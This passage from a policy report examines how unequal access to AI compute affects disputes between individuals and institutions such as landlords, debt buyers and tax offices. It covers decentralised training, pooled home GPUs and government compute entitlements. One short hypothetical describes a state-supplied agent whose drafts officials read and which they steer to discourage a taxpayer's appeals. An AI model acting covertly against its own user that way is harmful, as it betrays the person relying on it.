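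Real limits work somewhat less well than this. A five-page limit restricts what the judge reads, but the landlord can still pay for a thousand drafts and submit the best one. The advantage is small if extra drafts soon stop helping, as they probably do for a letter about a late fee. It is still unclear whether people with AI do better in small claims courts.

### One debt case, step by step

Debt buyers are companies that purchase unpaid debts cheaply and sue over them in bulk. If the defendant doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which orders payment without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt cases in the Los Angeles Superior Court.

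Suppose a debt buyer purchases 10,000 debts of $2,000 each for $80 apiece and spends $300 on filing and delivering each lawsuit, for a total of $3.8 million. It collects an average of $1,000 from each judgment and drops any case in which the defendant responds, because a contested case costs too much. If 6 percent of defendants respond, it collects $9.4 million and makes $5.6 million in profit. If AI agents raise the response rate to 70 percent, it collects $3 million and loses $800,000.

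But the debt buyer can use AI too. If it can contest each case for $50 and win 70 percent of them, it makes $3.75 million even when 70 percent of defendants respond. The defendants' agents have cut its profits by a third, but suing is still profitable.

If one of these defendants made the last payment in March 2022 and the debt buyer sues in June 2026, the lawsuit is three months too late, because California allows four years. A personal agent can read a typical 55-page case file for well under a dollar, spot the dates and draft a response. Having a thousand times as much compute doesn't help the debt buyer here. But the agent can't help if the papers never reach the defendant, or if the defendant is too frightened to open them.

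Next, the debt buyer says that bank records show a $25 payment in September 2022, which would mean the lawsuit was filed just before the deadline. The defendant denies making the payment, and more reasoning by either agent can't establish who is right. The richer side's resources matter at this step, mainly because the debt buyer can pay for records and a witness, while the defendant may lose a day's wages to attend the hearing.

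If the bank has no such record, the debt buyer can drop the case before a judge rules. The defendant owes nothing, but none of the other 9,999 defendants benefits. Galanter described this power to choose which cases to fight.

The court could protect people who never respond to a lawsuit. Its staff spend about four minutes on each of up to 30,000 default requests a year. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

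Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and points to the relevant passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those using it were 6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement. If such a check cost $1 per case, the court would spend $30,000 a year to run it on every request. Defendants would then get some protection without having any compute of their own.

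When an insurer refuses a claim, it keeps its money if the customer does nothing. An AI agent can compare the refusal with the policy and write an appeal. If the dispute is about whether a treatment was medically necessary, the customer still needs a doctor's evidence, and the insurer can afford more experts.

### What courts and professional rules allow

Judges' time is limited, and AI can't easily add to it. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports a warning from Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court, who also said AI had introduced access-to-justice problems. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. If cases take longer as a result, a company can usually wait more easily than someone who needs the money for rent.

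Laws against the unauthorised practice of law can also limit the help people get. In most American states, only licensed lawyers may apply the law to a person's particular situation. These laws protect people from bad advice, but they make it risky to offer cheap help with simple problems.

New York has a tick-box form for answering debt lawsuits, but one question asks about "laches", the defence that the other side waited unfairly long to sue. A nonprofit called Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to explain the form. A federal judge protected it from prosecution under the state's laws against practising law without a licence, but an appeal court overturned that decision. It is unclear how these laws apply to AI. The uncertainty hurts individuals most, because a company can have its own lawyers use whatever AI they like.

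Arizona and Utah have experimented with looser rules for businesses that offer legal help. Curl and colleagues report that the number of authorised organisations in Arizona grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah received only 20 complaints about its scheme, but it later tightened its requirements, and the number of authorised organisations there fell from 39 to 11.

### Procedures that make resources matter less

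Limits on discovery can stop one side from exhausting the other. If a landlord's agent can write 500 requests for a dollar and each takes the tenant an hour to answer, a cap of ten saves the tenant 490 hours. But a strict cap can also hurt a tenant who may need the landlord's emails to prove that the landlord ignored complaints about a boiler. Courts could avoid this by setting different limits for each side, based on who holds the evidence.

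Curl and colleagues also discuss having judges appoint neutral experts, whom both sides pay. In a dispute over what caused damp in a rented home, a neutral engineer would make it less useful for the landlord to hire three engineers to blame the tenant, but the tenant may struggle to pay half of the neutral engineer's bill.

Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs can make resources matter more, even if it seems fair. Suppose $600 is at stake and the contest exponent is 0.5. If each side pays its own costs, each does best by spending $75. If the loser pays both sides' costs, each does best by spending $300, because there is more to lose and the winner gets its money back. The loser pays $600 in total, and a tenant who can't risk that may give up before the case starts. A low cap on the costs a winner can recover would reduce this problem.

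Under some American consumer and civil rights laws, a company that loses must pay the individual's legal fees, but an individual who loses doesn't normally have to pay the company's. A lawyer can then afford to take a strong case over a small sum. The company also has less reason to drive up the individual's costs, because it may have to pay them. People who represent themselves with an AI agent benefit less, since American courts generally don't award lawyers' fees to someone who had no lawyer.

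## Pooling individuals' computers

Individuals could try to get more compute by combining the machines they already own. The world's gaming cards alone may have about half the raw capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but the cards are scattered across millions of homes.

### Work that splits into independent pieces

Volunteer computing projects have combined home computers for decades. SETI@home, which began in 1999, sent volunteers' computers short pieces of radio telescope recordings to search for signs of other civilisations. BOINC, software that grew out of it, lets people donate their computers' idle time to many scientific projects. A server sends each computer a piece of work that doesn't depend on anyone else's, and the computer returns the answer hours or days later. If no answer comes, the server sends the piece to someone else. It can also give the same piece to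 two volunteers and compare their answers.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, grew rapidly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Folding@home's *2020 in review and happy new year 2021* reports that more than 400,000 devices joined within two weeks and that the project had over 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. In April 2020 the project reported a speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*. That figure may overstate how much was running at once, because the project's total included any machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, as Shilov (2020) explains in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*.

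In 100 days at that speed, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the training compute of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But its volunteers couldn't have trained GPT-4, because training doesn't split into independent pieces.

### Why training is harder to share

In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The machines then exchange and average these changes before any of them starts the next batch. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years.

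The model also has to fit in memory. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs more than a terabyte, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes.

Home computers also drop out without notice, and in ordinary training one departure stops all the other machines. Even in a data centre, Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. A run that the company Pluralis opened to the public in 2026 had 607 departures in 40 days, with only about 60 outside machines taking part at a time. Its daily rate of departures per machine was roughly 500 times Meta's daily rate of interruptions per chip.

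### How developers get around these problems

Machines can exchange updates less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains its own copy of the model on as many as 500 batches before it shares the combined change, which cuts communication up to 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of copies, because they diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 copies might need six times as much compute as ordinary training to get the same result.

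Developers can also make each update smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which machines sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so each block of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine kept what it hadn't sent and added it to a later update. In a typical round, the machines computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds.

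If a model is too big for one graphics card, developers can split it into stages. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how Pluralis divided a 32-layer model into seven stages, so each volunteer's machine held four layers. The machines passed compressed results from stage to stage, and if one left, others holding the same stage took over its work. This method gets more efficient as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines exchange but quadruples the computation.

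To catch bad work, Covenant's system tested whether updates improved the model's predictions on samples of text. It penalised contributors whose updates helped more with random text than with the text they had been assigned, since those contributors might have copied someone else's work. Pluralis checked that each machine was running unmodified software.

### Who took part in the largest runs

The table compares the main models that developers have trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant are based on an assumed six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

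| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Outside participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of machines, with 112 H100 chips |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved providers only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 at a time and at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 machines at a time and 330 in all |

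At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used about as much compute as the largest of those runs. Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

Few of the participants were people with home computers. Covenant's participants were each expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. INTELLECT-1 also used data-centre chips, and Nous Research says the machines in its training network, Psyche, are spread across data centres.

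Pluralis limited its run mostly to consumer and workstation graphics cards, and 55 percent of the outside machines had one of two top gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer normally has, so many were probably servers. The outside machines connected from only 208 internet addresses. The whole network had the raw capacity of about 40 H100s, and Pluralis supplied at least 30 percent of that. Machines at another 404 addresses tried to join and never got in, so the network wasn't short of volunteers.

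Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on the same test, where guessing gets 25 percent. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move to smaller experiments and to further training of a model from ByteDance. Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

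The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract so much hardware. Judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, it thinks the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Large companies can also use these methods to link their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a single training run across a dozen such sites.

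### How much could home graphics cards provide?

The table assumes the same 200 million gaming cards as before, each equivalent to a twentieth of an H100 and available for four hours a day. It also uses the efficiency Avraham and colleagues report for their network, which was 63 percent of a data centre's. It covers three levels of participation.

| | 280,000 cards (Folding@home's peak) | 2 million cards | All 200 million cards |
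|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity in H100s | 14,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Available four hours a day | 2,300 | 16,700 | 1.7 million |
| After losses in efficiency | 1,500 | 10,500 | 1.05 million |
| Share of Colossus 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 71% |

Even if every gaming card in the world joined, the pool would have less usable compute than one data centre. If owners left their computers on for 12 hours a day, these estimates would triple, but the share of owners who join matters much more. The estimates are generous in one respect, because Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of memory on each card and most gaming cards have far less.

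### Running agents on pooled computers

Running an existing model is much easier to share among computers than training one. If every home runs its own small model, the computers hardly need to communicate. Home computers can also run larger models than before. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes software that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on one gaming computer. The model consists of 24,576 small "experts", and only ten of them process each token.

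A pool lets people borrow computers that others aren't using. Suppose a million members each have a computer that can run four agents and is available for four hours a day. On average, about 670,000 agents can run at once. If 1 percent of members need help at the same time, each can have 67 agents instead of four. A tenant could use them to read thousands of pages of building records in an afternoon.

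But renting a little more than one GB300 chip would give the tenant about as many agents, running a much larger model. A gaming computer that draws 600 watts uses 150 watts per agent, while Colossus 2 would use about 36. So a pool is a poor way to save money, although it would still work if cloud companies rationed their chips or refused to serve someone. A pool also puts the tenant's privacy at risk, because the landlord could join too, and the owner of a borrowed computer may be able to read the tenant's files.

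Spreading one large model across many homes makes it slow. Kimi K2.6, at about 500 gigabytes, would need 20 top gaming cards if each held 25 gigabytes. Every new token has to pass through all 20. If each step takes 28 milliseconds, the median network delay among Pluralis's contributors, a token takes 0.56 seconds, not counting computation. Writing 10,000 tokens would take more than an hour and a half, compared with under six minutes at 30 tokens a second. The cards could work on other people's requests in the meantime, so the pool's total output might still be reasonable.

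A tenant with a week to answer a letter could tolerate the delay. Disconnections are a bigger nuisance. If each of the 20 computers has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting during the job, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one does, and when one does, another machine has to take over its work.

### Who controls a pool that pays its contributors?

Covenant-72B's contributors worked through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a tradable digital coin called TAO. Payment helps explain why owners of expensive chips took part, and why others were ready to replace those who left. But a network that pays for useful computation attracts the cheapest suppliers, which are usually data centres.

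The coins don't necessarily give contributors control either. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group in charge of upgrades and had cut off payments to Covenant's projects. Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend payments.

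The price of TAO fell 15 percent within two hours of Covenant's announcement, so contributors who had kept their coins lost money because of a dispute between two executives. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Dare sold holdings worth roughly $10 million that day.

Steeves then replaced Covenant's project with a contest in which whoever had the best model received all the payments until someone produced a better one. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes his promise: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." By August the contest had produced a 10-billion-parameter model, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*.

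If each coin carries a vote, an outsider can buy control. Suppose 100,000 households each hold $100 worth of coins. An institution could outvote them all for a little over $10 million, plus any increase in price caused by its own buying. A cooperative could instead give each member one vote and pay them in credits that they can only spend on running agents. But members couldn't use those credits to pay their electricity bills, so fewer people might join.

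Control also depends on who holds the finished model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes splitting a model among contributors so that none of them can extract the whole model. The contributors could then charge for its use and share the income. But a member who disliked a change in the network's rules couldn't leave with a copy, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model.

Institutions can also rent the same home computers. Startups already offer to rent people's idle gaming PCs, though Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* notes that nobody has shown this to be profitable. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a similar Microsoft proposal for AI training. If Microsoft paid more than a cooperative, people's home graphics cards would add to Microsoft's compute.

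### Is a good open model enough?

Supporters of pooling can reply that it doesn't have to match the frontier, as long as it can keep a good open model available. The estimate above gives this some support, since the pool of 2 million cards could do about 3.6 × 10²⁵ training operations in 100 days, assuming that an H100 reaches 40 percent of its peak speed. Even if the pool needed six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result, its work would equal 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a data centre, about 12 times what went into Covenant-72B. But 2 million cards is more than 30,000 times the number of outside machines that Pluralis coordinated at once.

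There are easier ways to get an open model than pooling individuals' computers. Companies already release open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Donors can also support training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open run on compute donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori. At six operations per token for each parameter used on that token, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

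Both routes depend on a company or a donor that could stop at any time. If it did, people would still have the open models they had downloaded, and a pool could improve those for much less than it would cost to train a new one. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 in a similar way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 groups of machines ran the model on practice problems, and the training then favoured its better attempts. Most of that work is inference, so it suits scattered computers much better than training from scratch does. Volunteers could use the same method to make an older model better at checking leases, although it might still negotiate badly against the landlord's newer one.

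## Giving everyone an entitlement to compute

People could receive compute from a government or an AI company instead of pooling their own computers. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "universal basic compute", after universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

### From a slice of GPT-7 to a public fund

Altman had already tested cash payments. TechSpot reports that his experiment gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he now imagined giving everybody a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a hypothetical future model. People could use their share, sell it or donate it to cancer research. He thought the share might become more valuable than money.

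OpenAI's later proposals concern both access and ownership. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in 2025 for a "Right to AI" that starts with a strong baseline for everyone. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* repeated the proposal in April 2026 and added a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other firms on behalf of all citizens. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) went further and made it a company goal to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, meaning an AI about as capable as a person at most things.

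By then Altman had less faith in cash and preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in Weeks).

An entitlement to compute could take several forms:

- a tradable share, which people can use, sell or give away, as Altman suggested in 2024
- a fixed allowance of use that nobody can sell, like the compute allowance Krier suggested for poor users
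- a free subscription, which the government buys from an AI company
- publicly owned compute, where people apply for time on the government's chips

Governments have mostly tried subscriptions and publicly owned compute.

### What residents can get in late 2026

In May 2026 Malta became the first country to sign a deal with OpenAI to give people paid ChatGPT accounts for free. Anyone registered with Malta's online identity system can get a year of ChatGPT Plus after finishing a free course from the University of Malta (Min, 2026, *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*). People can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*).

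More than 29,000 people started the course in its first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). About 32,000 have now finished it, or roughly one resident in 18. Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus* values the subscription at around €240, so 32,000 subscriptions would cost about €7.7 million at retail prices. The public can't check what Malta paid. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the government refuses to publish the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information, though a minister said an opposition MP could see it in confidence.

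Malaysia's scheme is narrower. *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (The Star, 2026) describes an offer to people aged 18 to 30. They too must take a course, and their subscription lasts only three months (钛媒体, *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”*). Strong demand led the government to add another 100,000 places in October (Abd. Halim, 2026, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*). The 200,000 places would still cover only about 3 percent of Malaysians that age.

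South Korea plans to offer all 52 million residents a chatbot and an agent for public services until 2030 through its AI for All programme, and at least half of the models must be Korean (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). People will be able to ask the agents to make bookings and payments by messenger, phone call or text message, so they won't need a good computer (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). The services are due to launch on December 15 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*).

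PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) describes the access as unlimited, but the government is contributing few chips. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the three groups of companies running the services will share 512 NVIDIA B200 chips this year. That is one chip for every 100,000 residents. If each chip could run 57.5 agents, the rate NVIDIA reports for its newer GB300, the chips could run about 29,000 agents at once. Shared equally, that would give each resident 49 seconds of agent time a day, enough to write about 1,000 words. The service can feel unlimited if most people rarely use it, or if the companies add their own chips and run smaller models.

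In the United States, recent deals have equipped officials rather than residents. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced in September 2026 that federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay no licence fee and half the usual price for usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* followed in December with similar terms for the state's workforce, and predicted faster processing of applications. Faster processing may well help a person with a simple benefit claim. But a benefits office can now run twice as much AI on the same budget, while a claimant who disputes its decision gets no discount.

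### Public compute for researchers and firms

Governments have also set up computing programmes with their own chips or with donated and subsidised capacity.

| Programme | Intended users | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Researchers and teachers at American institutions | Free computing time from agencies and companies, in a pilot that began in 2024 |
| EU AI factories | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | 19 chosen by October 2025, with free time for small firms' development work |
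| IndiaAI | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | About 38,000 chips by late 2025, at roughly 75 US cents an hour |
| CalCompute, California | Researchers, start-ups and community groups, in the original plan | A public cloud, which a consortium must report on by 1 January 2027 |

A student in India could rent a chip for four hours for about $3, but none of these programmes is for a tenant who wants help with a lease. The programmes could still help tenants indirectly if, for example, a university group used its free computing time to build an open-weight model for housing law questions or to test which personal agents negotiate best.

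CalCompute first appeared in a 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did, and that the company's "Right to AI" now resembles part of that bill. OpenAI may have opposed the bill for other reasons, since most of it dealt with safety. A 2025 law, SB 53, revived the plan, but California will build the cloud only if legislators fund it.

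In a list of policy ideas, OpenAI (2025) also proposed a national stock of compute, called the American AI Leadership Reserve. It would be modelled partly on the country's emergency oil reserve and would secure long-term access to compute by contract. Its purpose was national leadership in AI, but a government could use a similar reserve to keep personal agents running when companies ration their chips.

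### How much an equal share would run

Epoch AI estimated that the newest NVIDIA chips in place at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. If that capacity has since grown 4.6-fold, as the world's capacity to run agents recently did in a year, it is now between 2.3 billion and 92 billion. Split equally among 8.3 billion people, that is 0.28 to 11 tokens a second each, enough for everyone to run one agent at 30 tokens a second for between 13 minutes and nearly nine hours a day. The lower end is more realistic. Older chips and those from other makers would add something to the total.

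Dividing all of those chips' capacity equally among people would leave none for companies, hospitals or research. If governments claimed a tenth of it and divided that equally, each person would get between 1 and 53 minutes a day.

A realistic programme would start from a budget. An allowance of $20 a year for everyone in South Korea would cost about $1 billion. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, it would pay for 17 jobs per person like the $1.12 rent letter described earlier. A cheaper open-weight model could do many more for the same money.

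Institutions would still have far more compute. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, which would cover 120 people's allowances for a year. Altman has said that OpenAI spent about $10 million on its Navier–Stokes proof, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview. That would cover half a million people's allowances for a year.

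Subscriptions cost more. A $20 monthly plan for all 340 million Americans would come to about $82 billion a year at retail prices. If only one in 18 took it up, as in Malta so far, the bill would be $4.5 billion.

The unit of the allowance also matters. An allowance of 10 million tokens would cover less work if newer models used more tokens for the same job. Altman dislikes charging by the token, and OpenAI planned to charge a total price for each task instead, but customers objected because they feared prices they couldn't check. An allowance in money avoids both problems, and it buys more help each year as long as the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling.

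### What happens if people can sell their share

If everyone gets a share of compute worth $10 a month and 90 percent of people sell theirs to companies because they need the cash, companies end up with 90 percent of the compute that was supposed to balance their power. Nobody has cheated the sellers, who may have preferred $10 to a little more help from an agent. But their share then works like a small basic income and doesn't help them in a dispute with a landlord.

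Selling a share of compute permanently is riskier than selling one month's use of it. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and investors ended up with much of the property. Alaska avoids this with its oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend but gives them no stake they can sell. A government could likewise give people compute each month but no permanent stake to sell, so that someone who sold this month's use would still get next month's.

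Letting people give compute away can also help them act together. If 300 tenants each donated one month's compute, worth $10, to a lawsuit against their landlord, they would have $3,000 worth, three times what the landlord spent in the earlier example. A ban on all transfers would prevent that. It might be better to let people donate their compute to a tenants' union but not sell it to a company, though some companies would probably set up sham unions to collect it.

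### When a floor is enough

A fixed allowance or a subscription guarantees everyone some help, but it doesn't limit the compute ratio, because the other side can always buy more. Hybrid Horizons interprets OpenAI's plan as this kind of settlement in *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, with ordinary AI for everyone and rapid progress at the frontier.

OpenAI replies that people don't need the strongest models. In a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company argues that taking part in the AI economy should depend on having useful, affordable and private AI. This is right for a tax return or a diagnosis. In the earlier example where an agent's score levelled off at 65 after $30 of spending, a $20 allowance would get a tenant to 63.

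A floor can work in a contest too, if little is at stake. Suppose a tenant spends the whole $20 on the $600 rent dispute, and the contest exponent is 0.2, the rough figure from the opponent-simulation experiment. Even a landlord with millions of dollars does best by spending only about $30, because spending more on compute would cost more than the expected gain. The tenant then has a 48 percent chance of winning.

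If the case would set a precedent worth 100 times as much to the landlord, the landlord's best budget rises to about $2,400 and the tenant's chance of winning falls to 28 percent. A higher exponent also hurts the tenant. With an exponent of 1 and no precedent at stake, the landlord would spend about $90 and the tenant would win 18 percent of the time. So an allowance protects people best in small disputes where extra compute adds little, and least where an institution is fighting over a rule that affects thousands of others.

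Equal allowances may not give people equal help. Sharp and colleagues point out that people also need digital skills and an agent that works in their language. The courses in Malta and Malaysia may teach some of those skills, but they keep out anyone who doesn't finish. Korea's phone and text services should be easier to use for people who avoid computers.

### When the supplier has power over the user

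Suppose a Korean taxpayer uses the government's free agent to appeal a tax bill. If officials could read the drafts, they would know the taxpayer's best arguments in advance. They could also have the agent discourage weak appeals, and then moderately strong ones. Neither would take much compute, because the tax office would be influencing the taxpayer's agent directly.

The state pays public defenders to represent people it prosecutes, and they mostly do so loyally because laws and professional rules protect their independence. The law could protect an entitlement to compute in a similar way, by stopping officials from withdrawing it during a dispute and letting people use it with any approved provider. Kapoor and colleagues suggest running personal agents on people's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, which would make it harder for others to read what people draft with them.

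Companies can gain power over users in the same way. Weeks warns that private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and prefers public laws and progressive taxes. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely most on their agents, so they would suffer most if a service failed or ended. After Malta's free year, for example, someone who handles all their bills through ChatGPT may have to start paying or learn to use something else. Having several providers helps only if people can take their records with them.

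### Taxes, caps and duties on institutions

Other proposals target those who have the most compute. A tax on compute would make it more expensive to run very large numbers of agents. *Position* (2026) proposes the most direct version, a tax on AI by the token. Suppose such a tax doubles the landlord's price and exempts the tenant. The landlord's $1,000 then buys half as much, and the compute ratio falls from 1,000 to 500. With an exponent of 0.2, the landlord's chance of winning drops from 80 percent to 78. The revenue would probably help tenants more than the higher price would, especially if it paid for their agents.

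AI executives mostly propose taxing profits or ownership. OpenAI's April ideas include shifting taxes towards capital, and The Next Web (2026) reports that they also cover automated labour. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. These taxes would share out the gains from AI, but a landlord could still use as much compute as before.

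Taking payment in shares could change who owns the compute. Gardels reports that Altman has proposed an annual levy of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, payable in shares to a public fund. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 28. Altman's more recent idea is smaller. AI companies would give 5 percent of their equity to American public funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Five percent of a $1 trillion company would be worth about $147 per American.

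A fund that owned half of an AI company could vote on how the company used its data centres. But whoever ran the fund would cast those votes, so the fund could concentrate power in the government unless citizens had some control over it.

Competition law, which Kapoor and his co-authors also want to use, can apply to companies that use their control of chips or platforms to shut out others. It could also keep landlords competing for tenants. But it does little about a tax office, which has no competitors.

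A cap on the compute used in a dispute would limit the ratio directly. Courts could impose one on both sides, much as they limit the length of filings. Kapoor and his co-authors' idea of dealing only with equally capable agents is a voluntary version. But a cap may not limit the work an institution does before any dispute begins. In the earlier example, the landlord's best preparation budget was $400,000 for 20,000 flats, or $20 per flat, so a cap of $20 per dispute would allow all of it. A judge would also have trouble checking how much compute each side had used, particularly if the landlord ran a model on its own chips.

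Legal duties on institutions can help people who have no compute. EU data protection law generally lets people ask for a human to review an important decision that a company or public body made entirely by machine. OpenAI's list includes clear legal and technical limits on how governments use AI, with more oversight. Such limits could stop a benefits office from using its discounted agents to search old files for reasons to refuse a claim.

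Penalties can also make small wrongs worth contesting. Some American states make landlords who wrongly keep a deposit pay back two or three times the amount. If the same rule applied to service charges, at three times the amount, a tenant would get $45 back for an unlawful $15 charge. Even if the charge cost $30 to investigate, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance that it was unlawful was above two in three. The landlord could no longer protect a doubtful charge just by keeping it below the cost of checking, however many agents the landlord had.
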